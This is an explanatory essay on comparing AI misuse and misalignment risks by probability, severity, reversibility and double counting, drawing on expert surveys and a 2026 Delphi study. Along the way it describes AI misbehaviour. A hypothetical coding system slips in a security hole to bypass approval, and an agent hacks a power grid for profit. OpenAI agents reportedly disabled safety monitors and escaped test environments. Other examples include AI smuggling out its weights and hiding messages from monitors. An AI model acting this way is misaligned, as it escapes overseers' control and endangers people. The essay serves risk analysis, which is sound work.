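# Comparing AI misuse and AI misalignment risks on a common scale

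## What is being compared and why

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm in at least two ways. One is misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause harm, for example as a weapon or a means of control. Another is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Governments, companies and charities have limited money and time to work on both problems, and some of their decisions ease one while making the other worse. They therefore need at least a rough common scale for comparing the two.

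### Who or what causes the harm

In its profile *Catastrophic AI misuse*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours worries most about biological weapons. A group with little training could ask a language model how to carry out dangerous experiments on a virus, and the model could supply the practical knowledge the group lacks. Several leading models have already outscored human virologists on a test of such knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment supported by more than 30 countries and international bodies, says that a number of companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The risk in this case comes from the user's aims, since the system does what the user wants.

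*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), gives an example of misalignment. A company trains an AI system to write code and rewards it each time one of its changes goes live. The system learns to aim at getting changes live, which is close to the aim of writing good code but not the same. While human reviewers check everything, the difference hardly shows. Later the developers come to trust the system and check less. Although nobody asked it to, the system then slips in a security hole that lets it release code without approval.

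The DeepMind case is hypothetical, but milder real ones exist. TechCentral.ie reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI firm Hugging Face. That October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them critical and, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, had taken months to discover or disclose them. Bengio and colleagues report real misuse too, with criminals and state-linked groups already using AI tools in cyberattacks. None of these cases comes near a global catastrophe, but they show that neither misuse nor misalignment is purely speculative, though researchers still dispute where the boundary between them lies.

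Misuse covers two different groups of people. Terrorists and criminals are outsiders who have to get access to a system someone else built, by using prompts that get around its safeguards, stealing it, or downloading a version its developer has published. A government, or the head of an AI company, may already have the system and the authority to change it. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) draw a similar line between users and designers in *Misalignment or misuse?*, but they group thieves with designers, because anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work) can retrain it.

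This distinction affects what a comparison counts. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes "against the intent of the developer", which excludes developers who abuse their own systems. That seems reasonable in a company's plan for guarding its products, but in an estimate of total risk it would leave out what may be the gravest form of misuse, human takeover, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize lasting control over everyone else. AI takeover is the parallel outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. 80,000 Hours thinks large companies and governments such as those of the United States and China are more likely than terrorists to control AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the best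 closed ones, so that lead may not last long.

### How bad the harm is

Human extinction, for example from an engineered pathogen that killed everyone, is the simplest outcome to define. Existential catastrophe is broader and covers both extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) lists two ways of suffering such a loss while people survive: a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation continues in a terrible form that it cannot leave. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, includes the example of a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove, which would be a dystopia of this kind. Billions of people might live under such a regime, but it would still count as existential because of lock-in, meaning that values, institutions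 or a distribution of power become effectively permanent.

A recoverable catastrophe is one after which humanity can regain its former prospects. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, and the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people worldwide, but civilisation survived both. Grey and Segerie set their threshold for a catastrophe at roughly 10% of the world's population affected. They count workers who lose their jobs to automation as affected, so their threshold is far lower than one requiring 10% of people to be killed. Other studies use other thresholds, so two estimates of the chance of "catastrophe" may refer to quite different events.

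The distinction between recoverable and existential catastrophes is also less clear than it seems. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves examines whether to define existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value. A dictatorship with a one-in-a-hundred chance of ever falling leaves a good future possible, so on a strict reading humanity has kept its potential. But nearly all of the future's expected value has been lost.

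Cause and severity can vary independently, at least in principle. The scenarios below are illustrations, and researchers disagree about how plausible several of them are.

| Cause | Recoverable catastrophe | Existential catastrophe with survivors | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | A cyberattack cripples a country's financial system | An engineered pandemic ends civilisation for good | An engineered pandemic kills everyone |
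| Misuse by those in power | A government uses AI to control its population, and later falls | A regime uses AI to make itself permanent | A war between great powers with new weapons kills everyone |
| Misalignment | A system damages critical infrastructure before its operators regain control | AI systems take over and people live on without a say | AI systems take over and people die out |

The definitions of misuse and misalignment leave open whether people could recover from the harm each causes. The view that they would recover from misuse but not from misalignment might be roughly right, but it would need evidence.

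### Decisions that need the comparison

Suppose a charitable funder has $20 million to give away. It can pay for screening of synthetic DNA orders, which makes a pathogen harder to build, or for research into detecting hidden aims in AI models. Any split of the money implies a view of how misuse and misalignment risks compare, even if the funder never states it.

A developer faces a harder version of the problem when it decides whether to publish a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads the weights can strip out the safeguards, and that the developer can never recall all the copies. Publication also lets many more researchers study the model and find its flaws, which might include signs of misalignment. Keeping the weights private leaves the capability with the developer and whoever controls the developer. Bengio and colleagues describe one approach: judging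 a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. They caution that a series of small additions, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

Before releasing an AI system, designers must choose whether it will follow its operator's instructions as faithfully as possible or refuse certain instructions no matter who gives them. Faithful obedience makes unintended aims less likely, but an obedient system would serve an aspiring dictator as well as anyone else. This is part of why Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that refuses certain instructions is harder to misuse, but it may also be harder to correct if its designers gave it the wrong grounds for refusing.

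Plenty of useful work involves no such conflict. Shah and colleagues include monitoring and access limits in their plans against both risks. The comparison matters less for measures like these, though a funder still has to decide how much to spend on them.

### Expected loss

The usual way to compare unlike risks is by expected loss, which is the probability of each outcome times how bad it is, summed over outcomes. Here are two invented risks over the same period, with deaths as the measure of harm:

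- Risk A, a 10% chance of 10 million deaths: 0.10 × 10 million = 1 million expected deaths
- Risk B, a 0.1% chance of 8 billion deaths: 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million expected deaths

Risk B is a hundred times less likely than risk A, and its expected loss is eight times as large.

An analyst needs four quantities to compare misuse with misalignment on a common scale. Probability is the chance of each outcome within a stated period, since a 5% chance by 2030 is a very different claim from a 5% chance by 2100. Severity is the amount of harm, in a unit that suits both risks. Reversibility is whether humanity can recover afterwards, which a count of deaths does not capture. Tractability is how much a given amount of extra effort would reduce the risk. An analyst can rank the dangers without it, but needs it to decide where to spend the next dollar.

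The last two quantities can overturn the result of the first two. Suppose a $10 million grant would cut the probability of risk A by a fifth, or that of risk B by a hundredth. The grant would prevent 200,000 expected deaths if spent on A and 80,000 if spent on B, so it should go to A, even though B is the larger risk. But this comparison uses only the ratio of the death tolls, which makes the death of everyone equal to 800 catastrophes of 10 million deaths each. The number of lesser harms that an analyst counts as equal to one greater harm is called the severity weight. An analyst who also counts the future generations that extinction rules out will want a weight higher than 800, and if it is above 2,000, the grant should go to B.

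### Early attempts to collect views

For years, surveys of experts estimated AI risk as a whole. Müller and Bostrom, for example, surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post on the history of such surveys, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at around 7%. Neither figure distinguishes between the danger from a misaligned system and the danger from a malicious government.

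Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, tried to break the total down. In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then estimate the probability of five scenarios and a catch-all. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned systems, one a war that would not have happened without AI, and one misuse outside such a war. The median answer for each of the five lay between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for the catch-all. The median respondent put 50% on the three misalignment scenarios together. (Medians do not add up neatly, which is why this exceeds the sum of the separate figures.)

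The survey is weak evidence for ranking misalignment above misuse, though it appears to put misalignment clearly ahead. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and the median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Clarke and colleagues' question also excluded recoverable catastrophes, which may make up much of the danger from misuse. When a reader later used the results to compare whole fields of work, Clarke objected that the scenarios overlapped and that no field corresponds to a single scenario. For instance, certain kinds of better cooperation would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

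In *Compiling resources comparing AI misuse, misalignment, and incompetence risk and tractability*, a short forum post from May 2022, Peter4444 (2022) asked what experts thought about the relative size of these risks and how much work on each would help. Incompetence, where an AI system tries to do what people want and fails, seemed to Peter4444 the least worrying, partly because nobody would use an obviously incompetent system. Misuse and misalignment were harder to rank. Peter4444 had found almost no direct comparisons and nothing on the tractability of misuse. The available sources were detailed work on separate sources of risk, the 2021 survey (which gave numbers without the reasons behind them), and some opinions on how hard alignment is. Rohin Shah replied within two hours that such a comparison "mostly hasn't been done", and linked to the survey Peter4444 already had. Shah later led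 the 2025 DeepMind paper, which treats misuse and misalignment side by side but groups risks by the remedies they share and does not rank the two by size.

In a larger survey in 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how concerned they were about each of eleven scenarios. 80,000 Hours reports that 73% had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 73% about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether respondents found a scenario likely, disastrous or both, but estimating expected loss requires separate judgements of likelihood and severity. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* separates them, plotting experts' assessments of 24 AI risks by likelihood and severity, with and without mitigation. The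 distance between the two points for each risk gives some idea of how tractable the risk is, although a funder would also need to know what the mitigation costs.

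## Sorting harms by cause without counting them twice

Each of those surveys used categories its designers had drawn up in advance. Some scenarios fit both misuse and misalignment, and the rule for sorting them can determine which looks larger.

### A case that fits both labels

Suppose the owner of a small trading firm tells an AI agent to make as much money as it can and not to worry too much about the rules. The owner expects some insider trading. The agent bets against the shares of an electricity company, then breaks into the company's control systems and causes a blackout to make the shares fall. The blackout spreads, hospitals lose power for a week, and thousands of people die. The owner did not want a blackout and would have stopped the agent if it had asked.

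If misuse is harm that a person intends, only the fraud is misuse. It is less clear whether the deaths come from misalignment. The agent pursued the aim its owner gave it, to make money, but used means the owner did not intend. An analyst who treats the means as part of the aim will call this misalignment.

Published sorting rules give other answers. Grey and Segerie sort by who bears primary responsibility, which many people would say is the owner, who told the agent to ignore rules. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to the people who run them, sorts by the operator's intent. If an agent told to reduce cancellations starts harassing customers, the harm is unintentional when the company running it is well-meaning and abuse when the operator is malicious. The trading firm's owner falls somewhere between these two cases.

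Shah and colleagues describe a trading system whose owner has no bad intent. Its training rewards profitable trades and penalises insider trading only when someone catches it, so the system may learn that fraud is fine if nobody notices. They class this as misalignment. In a harder case, the owner has some bad intent, which makes the label disputable.

The effect on a comparison can be large. Suppose an analyst estimates a 10% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill at least a million people by 2050. Clear misuse accounts for 3 percentage points, clear misalignment for 3, and mixed scenarios, such as a much larger version of the blackout, for 4.

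| Treatment of the mixed scenarios | Misuse | Misalignment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as misuse | 7% | 3% | 10% |
| Count them as misalignment | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Split them evenly | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Count them under both | 7% | 7% | 14% |

The world is the same in every row. The ranking flips between the first two, and the last overstates the total by 4 points.

### Whose values the outcome serves

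One way to classify mixed cases is to ask who wanted the bad outcome. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Katja Grace (2020) interprets the usual labels this way: in misuse, the people involved wanted it; in misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not; and in an accident, nobody in power wanted it and it happened through error.

Grace then gives an example in which these labels are no longer useful. Companies can buy profitable AI systems that plan business strategy. Over time the systems gather resources and influence, and their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. Bob is deciding whether to buy one, which will determine whether his business thrives or struggles. He suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys one anyway, much as businesses run petrol vehicles even when their owners expect climate change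 to be a disaster. Eventually the systems spend all the resources in the universe on many thriving 21st-century businesses.

The outcome serves the strange values of the AI systems, which suggests misalignment. But it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which sounds to Grace like misuse. The technology's makers or legislators may have left the decision to Bob by accident. Grace concludes that the outcome needed both a misuser and a misaligned AI, and thinks this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future rather than an odd corner case.

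Part of the puzzle comes from using the word "misuse" broadly. Bob foresees the harm but does not aim at it, so if misuse requires intent, the case is misalignment. A drawback of this narrower definition is that a company that released a system expecting it to cause a disaster would not be misusing it either. An analyst could reasonably choose either definition but has to say which. Grace's main point holds under both, because an outcome can depend on several choices at once, which makes it somewhat arbitrary to attribute it to a single party.

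### Whether to drop the distinction

Richard Ngo goes further in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research done at OpenAI. He proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment because AI systems are turning from tools into agents. Misusing an agent mostly means telling it to do something on its own, and what happens after that instruction may look just like what happens when an agent turns harmful unprompted.

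Ngo argues that the technical work also overlaps. Monitoring AI systems for bad behaviour takes much of the same infrastructure as monitoring users. Detecting a model that behaves well until it switches to a different aim is similar to detecting a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted. Ngo also compares secret messages between AI systems to jailbreaking, where a person writes an input that gets a model to do something it should refuse.

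Ngo thinks the size of the actor matters more for governance than whether it is human. Publishing model weights looks dangerous if the worry is terrorists with biological weapons, but it might help the defenders if the worry is a state's weapons programme, which will have AI in any case. Likewise, a misaligned system on a lone server is a very different threat from one running throughout a major military. Ngo therefore prefers the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, and would mostly leave open who is in charge of it. The term would also cover cases where nobody can tell a human takeover from an AI takeover.

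The main reply is that the two problems still call for different safeguards, which is why Shah and colleagues separate them. Against misuse, a developer can vet users, protect the weights from theft and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Vetting honest users does little to stop a system that has harmful aims of its own. Against misalignment, a developer can supervise training more closely and restrict what the system can do if training fails. This training may not stop a terrorist, since a system that reliably obeys its users also obeys malicious ones. A single figure for "misaligned coalitions" would also hide the conflict that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see between some alignment techniques and preventing misuse.

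Ngo's analogies seem strongest for detecting and stopping an agent already acting, and weaker for preventing it from starting. A funder has to choose between measures of both sorts, which is a good reason to keep the distinction between misuse and misalignment and to record the actor's size alongside it. A scenario can still involve both risks. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their risk areas overlap. In one of their examples, a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, and they would start with the safeguards against both risks.

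### Several dimensions instead of one label

Analysts can also record several facts about each scenario instead of giving it a single label. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) do this in *The AI Risk Repository* for risks they collected from other people's lists. They record who or what caused the risk (a human, an AI or "other"), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's deployment. Their March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and they could code 86% of the risks this way. In 21% of the coded risks, the cause was ambiguous or lay in the interaction between people and AI. These percentages measure how the literature describes risks, not how much danger each cause poses, but they suggest that a two-way split would often force a choice the original writers never made.

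Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses seven dimensions:

- intent: whether anyone means the harm
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful
- entity: whether humans, an AI or a combination of them act
- polarity: whether one agent or many are involved
- linearity: whether the path to harm is direct or runs through feedback and cascades
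- reach: whether the harm spills over to outsiders
- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of one

Chin describes an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as intentional and carried out by humans. Chin attributes a sudden loss of control to an AI and marks the intent as "variable", and describes a gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents.

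This keeps information that a single label would lose, and it lets readers who disagree with the analyst's sorting rule regroup the scenarios. It also ties safeguards to features of a scenario. For instance, intentional harm calls for customer identity checks and tighter model security, while harm from many interacting agents calls for mapping how they interact. The blackout case could draw on safeguards for several features.

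Chin's approach requires more judgement calls and produces no ranking. Chin assigns no probabilities or severities and acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. The ratings can also be inconsistent. Chin rates the competency of gradual loss of control as "variable" in the discussion but "competent" in the summary table. The seven dimensions, six with two values and one with three, also make 192 combinations, far more than anyone could estimate separately. For comparing misuse with misalignment, the two most important facts are whether a person set out to do harm and whether the AI pursued something nobody intended.

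### Disasters that come first

Even after scenarios are sorted by cause, one can change the probability of another. If an engineered pandemic kills everyone in 2035, no AI system can take over in 2045. Statisticians call such dangers competing risks. *On competing risk and degradation processes* describes them as causes of failure that compete for an item's lifetime, as in a machine that stops when any one part breaks.

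Suppose misuse has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which would always come before any catastrophe from misalignment. If misalignment causes a catastrophe in 20% of the futures that avoid one from misuse, its overall chance of causing one is 0.9 × 20% = 18%. The total risk is then 28%, whereas adding 10% and 20% would give 30%. Both 18% and 20% are correct figures for misalignment, but the 20% assumes that misuse has not already caused a catastrophe, so analysts have to state what their estimates are conditional on.

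The 2022 blog post *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues that surviving misuse is the dominant factor in AI risk and deserves more investment than misalignment. The Future Fund, a charitable funder, had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment at 15%, given the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. According to the post, this figure makes sense only if we also assume that humanity first survives deliberate harm done with slightly weaker systems. The post argues that people will try whatever a new system allows. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E blocked pictures of famous people, but users of its openly released rival, Stable Diffusion, were soon making them.

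The table tests this by assuming that AGI arrives unless misuse causes an existential catastrophe first, and that the 15% applies to the futures in which AGI arrives.

| Chance that misuse is existential and comes first | Chance of getting past it | Overall chance of existential misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 90% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 67% | 33% | 5.0% |

The logic is sound, but the correction is small unless early misuse is very likely to be existential. With the correction, misuse would overtake misalignment when the probability of existential misuse reached about 13%, instead of 15%. The post's conclusion therefore depends on how likely existential misuse is, which the order of events cannot establish.

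The Future Fund's 15% was conditional on AGI being developed, so it excludes futures in which misuse ends civilisation before AGI. To get an overall figure, an analyst multiplies 15% by the chance that AGI is developed. That chance already accounts for the possibility that misuse ends civilisation first, so multiplying again by the chance of surviving such misuse would count it twice.

A recoverable catastrophe caused by misuse may change the later risk from misalignment, but it does not remove it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a severe AI-assisted pandemic, and misalignment risk is 10% without one. If the pandemic left governments too weak to supervise AI and raised the risk to 15%, the overall figure would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15% = 11%. If it made governments more cautious and cut the risk to 5%, the overall figure would be 9%. Medical statisticians face a similar problem. *Gaussian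 process regression for survival data with competing risks* (2013) notes that eliminating one risk to a patient will generally alter the others, because they share biological pathways. Subtracting misuse from today's estimates may therefore not give the right figure for misalignment risk in a hypothetical world without misuse.

The value of reducing one risk also depends on the others, since humanity has to survive all of them. Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths give an extreme example, with a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and an independent 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%). Participants in their experiment spread a fixed budget more evenly over such risks than was optimal. The effect is modest at less extreme odds. If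 the survival chances are 90% and 99%, adding a percentage point to the 90% does only 10% more good than adding one to the 99%.

### Counting each scenario once

Double counting is easiest when different people estimate the misuse and misalignment totals. Suppose a misaligned AI recruits a terrorist group and helps it release a pathogen. A biosecurity team will count the deaths because terrorists released the pathogen, and an alignment team will count them because an AI started the plot. Both have good reason to, but anyone who adds their totals counts the same deaths twice. Categories in expert studies can overlap in the same way, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) acknowledge about AI-aided bioweapons in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

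Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem. A heart attack may result from smoking, inactivity and poor diet together. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study, explains that researchers attribute such a case to each factor, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Each share is still useful because it estimates how much disease would disappear without that factor, but adding the shares counts some cases more than once. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* avoids this by giving weights to whole combinations of causes, and these weights sum to exactly 100%.

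Analysts can do the same for AI by asking two questions about each scenario. Would the disaster still have happened if nobody had set out to do harm? Would it still have happened if the AI had pursued only what people intended?

| Without harmful human intent | Without unintended AI aims | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | Still happens | Misuse alone |
| Still happens | Prevented | Misalignment alone |
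| Prevented | Prevented | Both needed |
| Still happens | Still happens | Other causes, or either one sufficient |

To avoid double counting, an analyst can put each scenario in exactly one group, assign it the probability that it happens before any other scenario that would rule it out, and add up the groups. In the earlier example, this gives 3% for misuse alone, 3% for misalignment alone and 4% for scenarios that need both, for a total of 10%. Eliminating misuse would reduce that total by 7 percentage points, and so would eliminating misalignment, provided no later disaster replaced the one prevented. Both figures are useful to a funder, but adding them would count the 4% twice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) shows that expected losses can be added even when the risks influence each other, as long as no loss appears twice and each estimate accounts for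 the interaction.

The rule still leaves room for judgement. In the blackout case, the classification depends on what the agent would have done if the owner had asked for lawful profits. If it would have attacked the grid anyway, the case is misalignment alone. If the permission to bend rules made the difference, both misuse and misalignment were needed. Bob did not intend harm, so his case is misalignment alone, unless the analyst follows Grace and also counts knowingly accepting harm as misuse.

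Often only the two published totals are available, without the scenarios behind them. If each total is 7% and both cover the same event and period, the chance of the event from misuse, misalignment or both is between 7%, if the scenarios overlap completely, and 14%, if they do not overlap.

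## Choosing a shared measure of harm

Estimates of misuse and misalignment risk can be compared only if they count the same kind of harm. A useful test for any measure is whether it counts the harm of an AI takeover in which nobody dies. For example, by 2035 AI systems could run every large company, army and government, and humans could be unable to remove them. People would have food, medicine and entertainment, and many would be richer than before, but neither they nor their descendants would have any say over how the world is run. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, but a measure that leaves out this harm will understate the risk from misalignment, even if the probability estimates are good.

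### Deaths, money and the future

Deaths are the easiest unit to defend. Nearly everyone agrees that they matter, governments already record them, and analysts can use them to compare AI with influenza or war. But a takeover that kills no one scores zero, whether it is carried out by an AI or by a dictator who seizes the world through surveillance and bribery. Counting deaths therefore understates the harm of both AI and human takeover, and makes an engineered pandemic released by terrorists look like the main danger. The count also cannot exceed about 8 billion, because it includes only people alive at the time.

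A monetary measure captures some harms that a death toll misses, such as a cyberattack that closes a country's banks for a month. But it is even worse than a death toll at measuring a bloodless AI takeover, which would count as a gain if the AI systems managed the economy well and output rose. It also undercounts harm to poor people, because their homes and businesses have a lower market price.

An analyst can instead estimate what share of the future's value an outcome destroys, which is close to the lost expected value that Greaves discusses. Extinction scores at or near 100%. The bloodless takeover can also score high, but the analyst has to judge how much worse a future without human control would be, and no observation made today would settle that. Someone who thinks people could live well under AI rule might say 30%, while someone who thinks self-government is most of what makes the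 future valuable might say 95%.

This measure is also nearly useless for disasters from which people recover. A pandemic that killed 2 million people and one that killed 200 million might both score close to zero if civilisation were back on course a century later, so a health ministry could not use the measure for planning. People disagree about how much weight the distant future deserves, but even those who agree on that would want a second measure for recoverable catastrophes.

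### Graded scales

With a graded scale, researchers don't have to choose a single unit. They list several kinds of harm side by side and set how much of each belongs in each grade. Saeri and colleagues built one by adapting two earlier frameworks for their 2026 survey of AI experts. It has five grades and ten kinds of harm. Three of the ten columns are below, slightly shortened.

| Grade | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
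|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

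The other columns cover toxic content, discrimination, human rights, privacy, and damage to infrastructure, property and the environment. An outcome can get different grades in different columns. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey with the University of Queensland, told experts to use the highest grade that applied.

The bloodless takeover kills nobody and may cost nothing, but it would probably reach grade 5 on this scale for its effect on democratic norms or human rights. Permanence also affects the grade in the democracy column, where an authoritarian takeover is severe and authoritarian lock-in is catastrophic. The physical harm column makes no similar distinction based on whether humanity can recover from a given number of deaths.

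Because the scale is so broad, it equates harms that few people would call equal. Grade 4 starts at roughly 100 deaths or $100 million, which implies $1 million per death. Grade 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. Rates like these follow from giving two harms the same grade, though Saeri and colleagues do not propose them as prices for a life.

The financial threshold for grade 5 was originally $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised it after testing the scale with six experts, because some risks already cost more than that every year. They did not raise the upper limit of grade 4, so a loss of $50 billion has no grade.

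### The 2026 Delphi study

The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Experts can then correct a misreading or adopt a good argument without having to defer to the most senior participant. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and published the results in June 2026. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

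The experts considered 24 risks from the AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues maintain. Each expert rated the severity of only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. They divided 100 points among the five grades to show how likely they thought each level of harm was over the following five years, in each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

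The table gives the average probability of grade 5 harm for the risks most relevant to comparing misuse and misalignment. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
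| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

The misalignment baseline of 17% is the sum of the 8-point drop that Saeri and colleagues report and the 9% that remained. Both numbers are rounded, so the true baseline could be anywhere from 16% to 18%.

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. With mitigations, none of the 24 fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

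At face value, these figures give weapons and cyberattacks a thin lead over misalignment, about 4 points under business as usual and 3 points with mitigations. But the confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks includes 17%, and the two averages come from different groups of people. Only 84 experts claimed knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, compared with 125 for misalignment. Saeri and colleagues warn that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in, and this effect may not be equally strong in both groups.

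The categories do not match the division between misuse and misalignment either. Saeri and colleagues put a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could come from misuse, misalignment or accident. Dangerous capabilities, which has the highest figure in the table, therefore includes both misuse and misalignment risk, and the study does not separate them. Power centralisation has a similar problem, since it covers everything from an unfair share of AI's profits to concentrated control that could end in human takeover.

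The first two categories also overlap, with AI-aided bioweapons fitting both. The repository's compilers had assigned each risk to the most relevant category, without treating the categories as mutually exclusive. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between companies or countries to build AI quickly, overlaps with the rest because it makes other risks worse. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, calling it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A race could lead a company to release a misaligned system, and an expert could reasonably count the damage under either heading. For these reasons, MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns readers not to combine the figures into one total.

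The comparison between the two scenarios is rough too. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. The biggest risks also had the most room to fall, so it is hard to tell whether experts thought these risks were easier to reduce.

The study's horizon also ends in 2030, so it would not count a takeover in 2035, however likely an expert thought it. This probably lowers the estimate for misalignment more than the estimate for cyberattacks, which are already happening. The final round ended before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and experts who answered the same questions today might well give a higher figure for misalignment.

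Experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, and Saeri and colleagues list misalignment among the risks with the most disagreement. One participant doubted that any AI tool was yet advanced enough to form its own goals. Another expected that by 2030 leading models would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, enough for a misaligned agent to mount a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. An average of these views is a fair summary of the panel, but it doesn't show how much the members disagree.

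### What the top grade hides

The scale would have a serious fault for this comparison even if the same experts had rated every risk and the categories didn't overlap, because it gives grade 5 to both a million deaths and human extinction. The 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and the 17% for misalignment are the chances of reaching grade 5, and they don't measure how far the harm would exceed that threshold.

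The experts' comments suggest they had very different outcomes in mind. One argued that cyberattacks already cause catastrophic harm every year, apparently by dividing the $100 billion threshold over five years to get $20 billion a year. The same person thought society could probably recover from large AI-driven attacks if it prepared for them. A participant rating misalignment gave examples ranging from a coding agent that deletes a company's database, at a cost of perhaps thousands of dollars, to an AI in charge of laboratory equipment that creates a virus and kills everyone. On this scale, five years of cyberattack losses and the virus would both count as catastrophic.

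A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. It uses the figures with mitigations, 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and 9% for misalignment, and assumes that extinction kills 8 billion people and every other grade 5 outcome kills 2 million. The shares in the first column are invented, because the study gives no split between extinction and other grade 5 outcomes.

| Share of grade 5 outcomes that are extinction | Expected deaths, weapons and cyberattacks | Expected deaths, misalignment |
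|---|---|---|
| None for either risk | 240,000 | 180,000 |
| 1% for weapons and cyberattacks, 10% for misalignment | 9.8 million | 72 million |
| 10% for weapons and cyberattacks, 1% for misalignment | 96 million | 7.4 million |

Misalignment is a smaller risk than misuse in the first row, about seven times as large in the second, and about a thirteenth as large in the third. The study's published figures are compatible with all three rows. Anyone who cites them as evidence that either risk is worse is making their own assumption about the split between the two.

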